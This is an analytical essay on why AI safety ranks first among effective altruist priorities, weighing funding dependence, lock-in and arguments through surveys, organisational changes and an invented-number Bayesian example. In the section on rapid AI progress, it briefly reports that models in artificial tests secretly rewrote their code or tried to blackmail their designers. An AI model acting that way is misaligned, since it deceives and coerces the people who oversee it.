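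The difference persisted in 2024. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people. Everyone else gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively.

This fits the long-held view that a committed core prefers AI and the wider membership prefers global health, but the measure may exaggerate the contrast. A reader of the 2022 results pointed out that the survey's measure of engagement favours people who work at EA organisations. Someone who has spent a decade at a malaria charity outside the movement could count as less engaged while being just as committed. David Moss, one of the survey's authors, agreed that engagement is not the same as commitment. He added that people who had pledged to give away a tenth of their income also leaned towards longtermist causes, which is harder to explain by where they work.

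Between 2022 and 2024, AI's rating rose while agreement with longtermism, the idea that the very long-term future matters most, fell slightly, so the spread of longtermism does not explain AI's continued rise. Respondents who agreed with longtermism still rated AI higher than those who didn't, but some respondents presumably now worry about AI for the sake of people already alive.

### How far to trust the surveys

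The survey is voluntary, so its respondents are not a random sample of the movement. People who feel they belong in the movement are probably more likely to respond than people who are drifting away. The number who rated causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024. If the missing people had different priorities, the averages would have changed even if nobody changed their mind.

The researchers have not published data that follow the same people over several years. The best substitute is a question from 2019, when 42% of 1,944 respondents said they had prioritised a different cause when they first became involved. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future. Many people had therefore changed their priorities, but the question missed those who had left the movement, including anyone who left because of the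 attention to AI.

Some changes in membership are too small to explain the trend. The share of respondents who were highly engaged rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. If they gave longtermist causes nine percentage points more than other respondents did, as in 2024, this increase would raise the overall average by only about one point. Ratings of AI also rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents.

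Who joins the movement could matter more than whether existing members change their minds. In the supplementary survey, 57.2% said they would at least probably have become involved even if the movement had not worked on the causes they cared about most at the time, but 31.5% thought they more likely would not have. A movement that visibly concentrates on AI could therefore lose many future supporters of global health before they join.

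The people who care most about AI may also be leaving EA. William MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety had become a field with its own institutions and that its student groups were often displacing EA groups at universities. If students who join an AI safety group never take the EA Survey, AI's rating in the survey could fall even as more people devote their careers to AI safety.

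Another reader of the 2022 results wanted to adjust them for funding, arguing that Open Philanthropy paid for most movement-building and most of that money went to longtermist work, so global health had kept its high rating despite a large disadvantage. Moss agreed that dividing support for longtermist causes by their three- or fourfold funding advantage would put global health ahead on nearly every measure, but he doubted that the adjustment made sense. He thought that extra money probably buys less and less influence, and that respected leaders had moved people towards longtermist causes partly by endorsing them, regardless of funding. Nobody knows the right adjustment, but Moss conceded that funding and influence affect each other.

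The 2024 survey's timing is a bigger problem than any of these. The survey began before 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI, before Anthropic's staff could expect to become rich from a stock market listing and before Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) saw its share of funding fall. It can show only the undisputed point that AI kept its rank while Open Philanthropy still dominated the field.

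### What leaders thought

AI has a clearer lead among the people who run EA organisations. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a private meeting of leaders who work on building the movement. On average, they wanted 26.8% of the movement's money over the next five years to go to AI, 15.7% to global health, 14.7% to farmed animals, 10.2% to community-building and 8.2% to biosecurity.

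AI's lead had narrowed since a similar survey in 2019. Its share was about the same in both years, while global health rose from 10.9% to around 16% and farmed animals from 9.5% to around 15%. Leaders were also less keen than in 2023 to promote AI safety above other EA ideas, even as money for AI was growing. Their agreement fell by more than one point on a seven-point scale, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone.

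But the organisers chose different guests each year, and in 2024 they favoured people who worked on the movement's image and funding. Individual answers within the group also varied widely, from about 5% to 45% for AI.

In *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (2024), Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, worried that such surveys could lead to circular reasoning. He feared that people would cite leaders' answers as a reason to emphasise existential risk, then invite more people who worked on it to the next forum, and that the new invitees' answers would confirm the emphasis. These surveys show what an invited group believed, but they are poor evidence that informed people independently reach the same ranking.

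### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours already ranked AI first, and in 2025 it kept that ranking and devoted more of its work to AI. It said in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.

80,000 Hours planned to publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, to do little or no research on careers in other causes, and to spend less time building the wider movement. It would keep its old articles online but might promote them less. It would still cover biosecurity and nuclear weapons where they affected how the arrival of AGI would go. It also said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

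These reasons partly meet the test for a ranking that follows arguments. 80,000 Hours pointed to a change in the world that made AI look more urgent, and argued that people had limited time to influence the technology before governments settled on laws and norms. It was less thorough about neglectedness, describing the work done so far as "fairly limited" without estimating how much the growth in funding had reduced the value of the next person or dollar. It also acknowledged that its withdrawal from other causes would leave them more neglected, which by its usual method is a reason for somebody else to work on them.

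One reader wished that 80,000 Hours had started a separate organisation for AGI and kept its own name for advice on many causes. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had considered a separate website and might still build one. But the existing site did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was, and it wanted to be honest about that.

The change is weak evidence about what organisations do once they no longer depend on their main funder, because 80,000 Hours still depended on its own. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, a secondary source, attributes 80% of the organisation's funding of more than $10 million to Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours already agreed with Coefficient Giving about AI and focused more narrowly on it while still taking the funder's money, which both sides of the dispute would have predicted.

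### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays broad, with limits

The Centre for Effective Altruism took the opposite public position. In August 2024, Robinson announced that it would promote the movement's principles, such as impartiality and attention to scale, over any particular cause. The Centre would still have to choose speakers and reading lists, and he expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause.

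At its main conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage content covered questions common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and 15% about animal welfare. That gave existential risk about 43% of all main-stage content, three times as much as global health. The introductory course was more balanced. The first three weeks used examples from global health and animal welfare, and the next three covered longtermism, AI and the idea that this could be the most important century in history.

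Robinson explained this by pointing to the Centre's funding, most of which came from the Open Philanthropy team that builds up the field of catastrophic risk. He did not think the Centre had to share all its funder's priorities, but he would probably have felt it was wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. The Centre also had to do well on measures its funder cared about if it wanted more money later. He wanted to run more events on other causes, but expected funders of those causes to be less willing to pay for community-building.

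This is some of the best direct evidence that Open Philanthropy's money affected the balance of causes at a central EA institution. Robinson respected the purpose of the team that provided the money, without needing to be threatened or persuaded. He also gave other reasons for the emphasis. In an informal survey, the Centre's staff chose existential risk as a key priority more often than anything else, and the Centre had long given weight to the views of leaders and experts. He thought these factors all supported the same emphasis, so the money may have reinforced a balance that the staff would have chosen anyway.

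Robinson rejected copying the Centre's priorities from surveys of its members. He argued that members had not all thought equally hard about causes, and that the Centre existed to improve the world rather than to satisfy its members. His position is reasonable, but it means AI could keep its place at conferences even if ordinary members came to prefer another cause.

He himself moved AI up his list after taking a job at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on global health and farm animals, among other things. For years he had resisted a friend's attempts to interest him in AI safety, which he once saw as "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He says he changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who shared his values, often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor. His account is consistent with both the critics' view that funded jobs spread the ranking and the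 defenders' view that arguments did, because his job brought him into the conversations that persuaded him.

The Centre repeated its commitment to principles in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), its report on the previous year, and listed dependence on a single funder as a risk to the movement. Its main steps so far had been to merge with EA Funds and hire a director to raise more money through the fund, but most of the planned diversification of funders had yet to happen.

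### From the long-term future to transformative AI

In August 2026, EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new one mainly supports technical safety and governance. EA Funds says that for now it will support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI.

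The Long-Term Future Fund once covered every threat to the long-term future, but according to its *Closing the LTFF*, it had already become mostly an AI fund over the few years before it closed. Replacing it with an AI fund was therefore a smaller change than it appeared. Its managers closed it because they had other work they considered more valuable and because some of the unusual grants they liked best created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, not because they had concluded that other risks mattered less. EA Funds attributed the new fund's narrow scope partly to its staff's lack of expertise in biosecurity and nuclear weapons and partly to a shortage of good opportunities in those fields.

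The new fund started with about $1 million in donations left over from the old fund. That money did not come directly from Coefficient Giving, although Open Philanthropy had been one of the old fund's donors. The managers sent most of the remaining balance to Lightcone Commons. The sums are small. Manifund estimates that the old fund gave $1.2 million in 2025 and that the two funds together will give $4 million in 2026.

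Ordinary donors nonetheless lost some choice. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which leaves Giving What We Can without either of the evaluators it had relied on for catastrophic risks since 2023. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says it approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for assessment, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Although AI is the movement's favourite cause, Giving What We Can's recommended funds do not include one for AI. It lists the Transformative AI Fund on its platform but does not yet recommend it, because the new team has no record to judge.

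### Donors' money

In Lucas Moore's rough estimate for 2025, global health received more money than AI or any other cause. Organisations other than Coefficient Giving gave only about a tenth of their money to work on catastrophic risks.

That tenth is the best available evidence of what donors less tied to Coefficient Giving prefer, and it doesn't suggest that they put AI first. But it partly reflects what fundraisers offer. Many of these organisations were set up to raise money for well-evidenced health charities, and someone giving £50 a month can more easily understand a bed net than a grant for AI governance.

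According to the EA Funds accounts, the Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined and about eight times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away that year. The difference may not reflect a preference for animals over AI, because the animal fund had a full-time leader and a new strategy, while the other funds were in what the Centre for Effective Altruism called "maintenance mode". A few large gifts could also account for much of the total. The figures show little more than that donors will support another cause when someone asks them well.

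The order may have changed in 2026. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations nearly matched what it expected to commit to AI. But $825 million of the GiveWell money was a late addition that Coefficient called "a one-off surge". If Coefficient gives GiveWell less in 2027 and keeps its AI spending steady, AI will move into first place in its budget even if no one there changes their view of which cause matters more.

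Whether AI led across the movement in 2026 depends on which donors are counted. AI could come out ahead of global health if the total includes everything that the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and other new funders expect to give. But most of those donors never ranked the two causes, so their giving is weak evidence of what effective altruists prefer.

### Where people work

AI probably ranks first in the movement's career support. Even before its change of strategy, 80,000 Hours prioritised people interested in AI risk for one-to-one advice. In 2025 it also decided to set a higher standard for the non-AI jobs it listed. MacAskill describes a strong supply of new AI safety researchers from fellowships and training programmes, and says many neighbouring subjects have almost nothing similar.

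It is much less clear where members work. Doctors and economists can find jobs in global health outside EA organisations, so counts of the movement's own vacancies miss many of them. MacAskill says that a new technical safety researcher at some companies could earn around $1 million a year, including shares. People may take such jobs for the salary, the status or the interest of the work, so growth in their number would not show that effective altruists had become surer of AI's rank. The money for these jobs comes from investors and customers rather than from Coefficient Giving.

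### The argument about crowding out

Open disagreement about AI's place among effective altruist priorities grew in 2025, mostly over how much attention other causes should still get. Some effective altruists argued that AI was not only the most important cause but also made other work nearly pointless. They reasoned that AI would cure malaria and replace factory farms if it went well, that nobody would be left to benefit from other work if it went badly, and that existing plans would soon be out of date if it merely transformed everything.

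Others thought this argument didn't prove enough. A bed net lasts about three years, so it can save a child well before any such transformation. A powerful AI that does what people want might make factory farming cheaper rather than end it, because most people still want cheap meat. And if AI makes the future too unpredictable for work on nuclear weapons, much AI safety work should look uncertain too. These replies support the value of other causes, but they don't show that the next dollar would do more good there than in AI safety.

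MacAskill wanted the movement to widen its interests without making AI a lower priority. He thought it would do more good by spreading people and money over many more problems, including the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups, mass persuasion and space governance. He suggested that about 15% of effective altruists should work mainly outside the traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more. He also wanted work on global health, animals, AI safety and biosecurity to continue.

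His proposal would make AI's rank harder to define. Most of the new problems he lists arise from AI, but a survey limited to "AI risks" might miss people who work on them. If someone moves from technical safety to the rights of digital minds, AI safety loses a researcher, but the movement remains just as focused on AI.

A sharper criticism was that the movement had stopped asking which cause is best. One writer accused 80,000 Hours of "effectively saying the analysis is done", and feared that people who had chosen AI safety as a way to do good would come to treat it as the goal itself. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, agreed that this challenge was fairly central to effective altruism, but replied that people and organisations have always needed to aim at something more specific than "the good". A malaria charity does this too, but many people went to 80,000 Hours to compare malaria with AI.

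In the forum discussion *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, one participant complained that editions of the movement's handbook had used introductions to other causes to argue for working on AI instead, and said that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism heavily favoured AI. The same person welcomed the change at 80,000 Hours, preferring its "blatant honesty" because young people could make an informed choice. Another participant worried that such a prominent organisation had narrowed its focus before anyone had filled the gap, although smaller services such as Probably Good still advise on a range of causes.

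People criticised AI's dominance in public, some under their own names and some from senior positions. Critics of Open Philanthropy had predicted more such criticism as other funding became available. But much of it came in 2025, when Open Philanthropy still supplied roughly two-thirds of philanthropic money for AI safety, and nobody has compared the amount of criticism from year to year. Those who criticised AI's dominance objected that it took up so much of the movement's attention that newcomers might never seriously consider the alternatives. Few of them wanted to put another cause first.

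## What the ranking's persistence can show about its cause

AI's high rank in 2026 is weak evidence against the view that only Open Philanthropy's continuing support keeps it there. It is almost no evidence about what put AI first a decade earlier, because a ranking can outlast its original causes, and rapid progress in AI gave effective altruists new reasons to worry about it just as new funders arrived.

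### The argument, premise by premise

Anyone who thinks the years 2023–2026 refute the critics is relying on something like this argument:

1. Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding fell.
2. The funders who made up the difference were independent of it.
3. AI stayed at the top of effective altruists' priorities.
4. If Open Philanthropy's money had put AI there, AI would have slipped once the share fell and independent money arrived.
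5. So Open Philanthropy's money did not put AI there.

If the four premises were true, the conclusion would follow. Each of the three factual premises is partly true. The share probably fell, but only in 2026. Most of the newer funders have their own money, but their staff and advisers overlap with the older network, and few of these funders ever weighed AI against malaria. AI stayed first on 80,000 Hours' list, while ordinary members rated it level with global health.

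The latest survey of members predates any fall in Coefficient Giving's share of funding. 80,000 Hours still put AI first in 2026, but nobody has shown that it had stopped relying on Coefficient Giving for most of its money. So no large group of effective altruists is known to have stopped depending on the funder and continued to put AI first.

Even if better data fixed all of these problems, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The premise that AI would have fallen in the ranking assumes that whatever created a ranking must continue in order to sustain it. If the ranking had become entrenched, the money could have put AI first in 2016 and made little difference by 2026.

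### How a ranking can outlast its cause

The economist Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of lock-in. Designers arranged the keys to stop early typewriters from jamming. Later machines largely solved that problem, but by then typists had learned the layout and manufacturers had built for it. Those investments kept the layout in use after its original cause had largely disappeared, so its survival is no evidence that jamming never mattered.

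Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies the same idea to political institutions. He describes "historical causes", events that start a pattern people keep reproducing after the events are over. His simplest illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red balls eventually stabilises, but it could do so at almost any value, and the early draws affect it far more than the later ones.

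In this kind of urn, the expected final share of red balls equals the current share. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, adding an extra red ball raises the expected share from 50% to 67%. Once the urn holds fifty of each, the same addition raises it only to about 50.5%. The effect of the early ball also lasts without any further additions. By analogy, Open Philanthropy's grants in 2015 and 2016, when few people worked on AI safety, could have done more to set the ranking than the far larger sums of 2026.

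The urn also shows why an outcome is poor evidence of how it began. Someone who finds the urn mostly red can't tell whether somebody added a red ball or the first few draws happened to be red.

The comparison with balls needs a mechanism that applies to people. Pierson points out that institutions encourage people to develop specialised skills, relationships and identities, all of which make leaving harder. People also choose what to join partly by guessing what others will join. A researcher who has spent five years studying the inside of neural networks has skills that are of little use to a malaria charity, and her friends and references are in AI safety. A student who expects the field to keep growing has a reason to enter it, and entering helps it grow. Pierson adds that people in complicated situations tend to absorb information that fits their existing picture and filter out the rest.

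He also helps the critics' case by arguing that when one side's power grows over a long period, others start to anticipate what it wants, and open conflict becomes unnecessary. Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism described a milder version of this when he said he would have felt wrong spending his funder's money on an animal welfare conference. A quiet, stable ranking could therefore mean either that people are still adjusting to a funder or that they no longer need it.

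It is less clear how strongly rankings lock in among effective altruists. Pierson writes mainly about politics, where laws bind people who dislike them, whereas an effective altruist can send next month's donation elsewhere. But one of his conditions fits closely. Politics has nothing comparable to the prices and profits from which firms learn that they are wrong, so mistakes can last. The same is true of AI safety, because nobody can easily observe how much a grant reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

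The movement's history suggests that its rankings aren't hard to shift and that AI's could slip too. Global health dominated the early surveys, as Rethink Priorities notes, but it lost its clear lead despite having established charities and much more money. Many members also changed their main cause after joining, as Rethink Charity found in 2019.

But most of those who changed cause moved toward causes that the movement's leaders and institutions favoured. Their moves are much weaker evidence that people would change cause against those preferences. Global health also took most of a decade to decline, and it still shared first place in 2024. A ranking that changes that slowly would look fixed to anyone who watched it for only a year after funding shifted.

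Other organisations have lasted a long time through much larger changes. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had each once enrolled more than 1% of the population, with a lower threshold for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. This makes persistence look less remarkable, but it doesn't show that AI's rank would last, because these groups were unusually successful and membership is not the same as a belief.

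Some social scientists would not call AI's rank path dependent without more evidence about how it began. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) quotes the sociologist James Mahoney, who reserves the term for sequences in which "contingent events set into motion institutional patterns". By "contingent" he means that earlier conditions cannot explain the events. Open Philanthropy's turn to AI fits that description badly, because effective altruists had been discussing existential risk for years and their arguments helped persuade Holden Karnofsky. The funder may have amplified a change that was already under way.

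Even if jobs, friendships and reading lists do keep AI first, that would not show that Open Philanthropy's early money determined the ranking. AI might have reached first place without Open Philanthropy, a few years later, because the arguments appealed to the sort of people who join the movement. In that case, the early money would have changed when AI reached first place but not the final ranking.

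Pierson warns against assuming that an institution arose because of a purpose it now serves. Both sides could make this mistake about AI's rank. A defender might see good arguments for AI today and assume they are why it came to rank first, while a critic might see that the ranking suits technology donors and assume they caused it. Pierson's remedy is to "go back and look", which here means examining what people believed and who was paying them between about 2011 and 2016. Events after 2023 are a poor substitute for evidence from that period.

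### A worked example with invented numbers

A calculation makes it easier to see what persistence can and cannot do. All the probabilities here are invented, and they measure nothing about effective altruism. The calculation compares three explanations:

- **Continuing dependence:** AI stays first because Open Philanthropy keeps paying for the work.
- **Funded start with lock-in:** Open Philanthropy's money put AI first, and careers, friendships and habits now keep it there.
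- **Arguments plus AI progress:** good arguments put AI first, and advances in the technology have kept it there.

In this example, each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third. If Open Philanthropy's share fell sharply, independent funders replaced it, and AI stayed first, that outcome would be surprising under continuing dependence, with a probability of, say, 0.3. It would be expected under the other two explanations, with a probability of 0.9 under each.

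Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the outcome under that explanation, which gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.7, gives the new probabilities, about 14%, 43% and 43%.

If the share barely fell, continuing dependence also predicts that AI stays first. Raising its figure from 0.3 to 0.8 gives about 31%, 35% and 35% (the total is 101% because of rounding).

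| Invented scenario | Continuing dependence | Funded start with lock-in | Arguments plus AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share falls sharply, AI stays first | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Share barely falls, AI stays first | 31% | 35% | 35% |
| Share falls sharply, AI drops | 78% | 11% | 11% |

A sharp fall in the share would have cut the probability of continuing dependence by more than half, whereas a very small fall hardly changes it. The record up to 2025 looks much more like the second case, and 2026 lies somewhere between the two.

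Lock-in and arguments come out equal in every row, as they would if both 0.9s were replaced by any other pair of equal figures. When two explanations predict an outcome equally well, seeing the outcome doesn't change their relative odds. Someone who began by thinking arguments six times as likely as lock-in would still think so afterwards, and someone who began with the opposite view would keep it too.

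In two of the three explanations, Open Philanthropy's money put AI first. Their combined probability starts at 67% and would fall only to 57% if AI kept its rank after a sharp drop in Open Philanthropy's share of funding. The change is small because much of the probability that continuing dependence loses goes to the other explanation in which money came first. That reason doesn't depend on the equal starting probabilities, though the exact numbers do.

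A drop in AI's rank would have been far more informative, raising the probability of continuing dependence to 78% (last row of the table). These years could therefore have strengthened the critics' case, but never their opponents' by much.

An outcome can help show whether lock-in or arguments keep AI ranked first only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, suppose AI progress stalled for five years, which has not happened, and AI still ranked first. If the probability of that outcome were 0.8 under lock-in and 0.3 under arguments, it would multiply the odds in favor of lock-in by 8/3.

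The calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although several can apply to the same person. A researcher might have joined because of an argument, stayed because of her friends and kept quiet about her doubts because of a grant. The best explanation for the movement could be a mixture, in different proportions for 80,000 Hours' staff than for someone who gives £50 a month.

### Rapid progress in AI

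AI progress is the biggest obstacle to inferring why the ranking persisted. It gave people a reason to rate AI higher in the same years that reduced financial dependence might have led them to rate it lower. If both happened, the effects would partly cancel out, and an observer who saw a stable or rising rating could wrongly conclude that funding had never influenced it.

The new reasons were substantial. In 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that evidence increasingly supported what had been theoretical arguments. It cited OpenAI's GPT-5, which had reached the company's own "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Other models had secretly rewritten their code or tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. Experts and skilled forecasters had estimated that AI matching top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic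 fivefold by 2028. Within months, leading models had some of those abilities. Coefficient Giving was asking other donors for money, so it had reason to choose alarming examples, but someone with no grant could still have found them persuasive.

In the invented example, progress makes AI more likely to stay first even if dependence continues. If that probability rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the results become 28%, 36% and 36%. A fall in Open Philanthropy's share would then be a poor test, though it would otherwise have been a good one.

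Statisticians would normally adjust for a confounder like this, but that is hard here because some of the concern about AI came from Open Philanthropy's own spending. Berger listed greater awareness of the risks among the results of the organisation's early commitment to AI safety, and gave the Center for AI Safety as an example. Funders like to claim successes, but this claim is plausible. Adjusting for public concern would remove part of the money's effect along with the technology's. Adjusting for the models' abilities would be safer, but people learned about those partly from researchers whom Open Philanthropy had supported.

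Earlier surveys don't isolate the effect of money either. AI's rating rose before ChatGPT, but specialists were already watching the technology improve. Elsey and Moss could not say how much of the general rise in concern about existential risks came from world events, from the movement's promotion of those risks, or from a change in who answered the survey.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 looks like a cleaner experiment, because a large source of money disappeared for reasons unrelated to AI's rank. FTX's Future Fund launched in February 2022 and had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August, according to an estimate from its grant database. If funding held up AI's rating, the loss should have lowered it, but the rating rose between the 2022 and 2024 surveys.

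AI kept its place after the collapse, which is some evidence against the broad claim that it needs an ever-growing supply of money to keep its standing. But this is almost useless as a test of the charge that Open Philanthropy's dominance keeps AI first. The collapse removed Open Philanthropy's biggest rival in the field and left it more dominant, so someone who believes the charge would also have expected AI to hold its place.

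Open Philanthropy also reduced the harm from FTX's collapse. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it said it was temporarily pausing most longtermist funding, but would honour its commitments and provide money where core grantees needed it to avoid costly disruption. It was also willing to consider funding FTX grantees who worked in its focus areas, so researchers who had lost FTX grants still had good reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought.

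FTX's money had also been around for only nine months. That is long enough to hire people and start projects, but hardly long enough for a movement's beliefs to come to depend on a new funder.

AI lost a donor when FTX collapsed, but global health lost expected income too, so the collapse was a weak test of what happens when AI alone loses funding. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year, up from $100 million, and tentatively planned to give another $500 million in each of the next two years. By April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was $251 million from Open Philanthropy that year and $102 million the year after. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* (2023) attributes the failure of Open Philanthropy's plans partly to FTX's collapse.

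A loss of funding can even be a reason to rank a cause higher. One donor wrote on the EA Forum that in October 2022 they had leaned towards giving to animal welfare, partly because FTX and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were putting so much into longtermist causes that these no longer seemed neglected. After FTX collapsed, the donor had to reconsider. People who reason like this will rate AI higher when it loses funding, which could hide any damage the loss did elsewhere.

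The effects of FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release are also hard to separate because the two events were less than three weeks apart. The 2022 survey opened before the FTX crisis and continued after it, so its results don't cleanly measure opinion beforehand. The scandal may also have changed who stayed to answer later surveys. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* reports that satisfaction with the community fell after FTX but remained generally positive. Nobody knows whether the people who left cared more or less about AI than those who stayed.

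### Other causes with the same funder

Another approach is to compare AI with biosecurity and farm animal welfare, which Open Philanthropy also supported. If the funder's backing raised a cause's standing, those causes should have benefited too. From 2022 to 2024, animal welfare's rating rose along with AI's, but biosecurity's fell slightly.

Animal welfare became more popular while its funding fell faster than that of the other causes. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* calculated from its figures that, between 2022 and 2024, grants fell by 23% for animal welfare, 13% for longtermist causes and existential risks (which include both AI and biosecurity), and 9% for global health. Good Ventures also stopped funding some kinds of animal work in 2024, before the survey opened.

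This counts against the view that members simply copy the funder's budget, but much less against a more complex account of how funding influences them. Grants made in 2021 may still have been paying for talks and campaigns in 2024, so opinions could follow money with a delay. The longtermist total also doesn't show whether AI's funding grew while biosecurity's shrank. And the same funder can give two causes different kinds of grants. A grant to persuade a supermarket to buy cage-free eggs probably adds fewer people to the movement than one that trains fifty students.

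Biosecurity's rating jumped between 2020 and 2022, and Elsey and Moss suggest that Covid may have contributed. If so, the rating may have declined later just because people worried less as the pandemic receded. Animal welfare had no comparable shock, so we can learn little about the effect of the two areas' shared funder by comparing their ratings.

Comparing causes at a single moment doesn't settle the question either. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd that global health received 44% of effective altruist donors' money, animal welfare 13%, and AI and biosecurity 10% each. In the 2022 survey, respondents rated AI about as highly as global health, even though global health had received more than four times as much money. Elsey and Moss also found that members wanted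 AI to get a larger share than it was getting, and global health a smaller one.

So total spending on a cause is a bad predictor of how highly members rate it. This doesn't refute the critics' argument about jobs, which depends on how much of the money pays people inside the movement. Testing that argument would require separating the money spent on salaries and training for effective altruists from the rest of each cause's funding, and nobody seems to have produced such a breakdown.

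### Whether any real test has taken place

A defender of the critics can make a strong case that diversification did not test whether AI's rank depends on funding. Such a test would require funding to fall. Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding fell, but its AI grants grew several times over, and other funders began making similar grants.

The new money also gave people no financial reason to rank another cause first. A researcher who moves from Coefficient Giving to the Survival and Flourishing Fund no longer depends on the first funder's opinions about AI safety, but will probably still need to work on AI to be paid, because the new funder puts most of its money there. Testing whether money sustains the ranking would require funders who were equally willing to pay that researcher to work on malaria.

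Coefficient Giving's share also fell partly because it sought out other donors. A funder is most likely to invite others into a field when it expects them to sustain it. The fall is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if Moskovitz and Tuna had lost interest in AI or lost their fortune.

This case is persuasive about the movement as a whole but less so about particular organisations, because Open Philanthropy stopped supporting some of them. MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, lost Good Ventures' backing and kept working on AI. If AI's place depended only on that one funder, at least some such groups should have switched to another priority.

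They were admittedly the groups least likely to do so. Their founders set them up to work on AI, their staff had chosen the subject, and other donors wanted them to continue. A local effective altruism group that lost its grant and had to decide what to teach newcomers would be much better evidence.

Still, a weak test can count against a claim that implies a strong prediction. Every person or organisation that puts AI first without Open Philanthropy's money is evidence against the claim that only this money keeps AI there. In the invented example where the share hardly fell, the continuing dependence explanation still dropped slightly, from 33% to 31%.

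The years from 2023 to 2026 were far from independent tests, because many of the same people were working on the same multi-year grants and reading the same news about AI. Three independent results like the one above would together lower the probability of continuing dependence to about 26%, but counting each stable year as independent evidence would greatly exaggerate the case against the critics.

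The broader charge, that money from any source keeps AI first, would stay at a probability of one third in this calculation whatever share of the funding Coefficient Giving supplied, because AI is as likely to stay first under that charge as under the other explanations.
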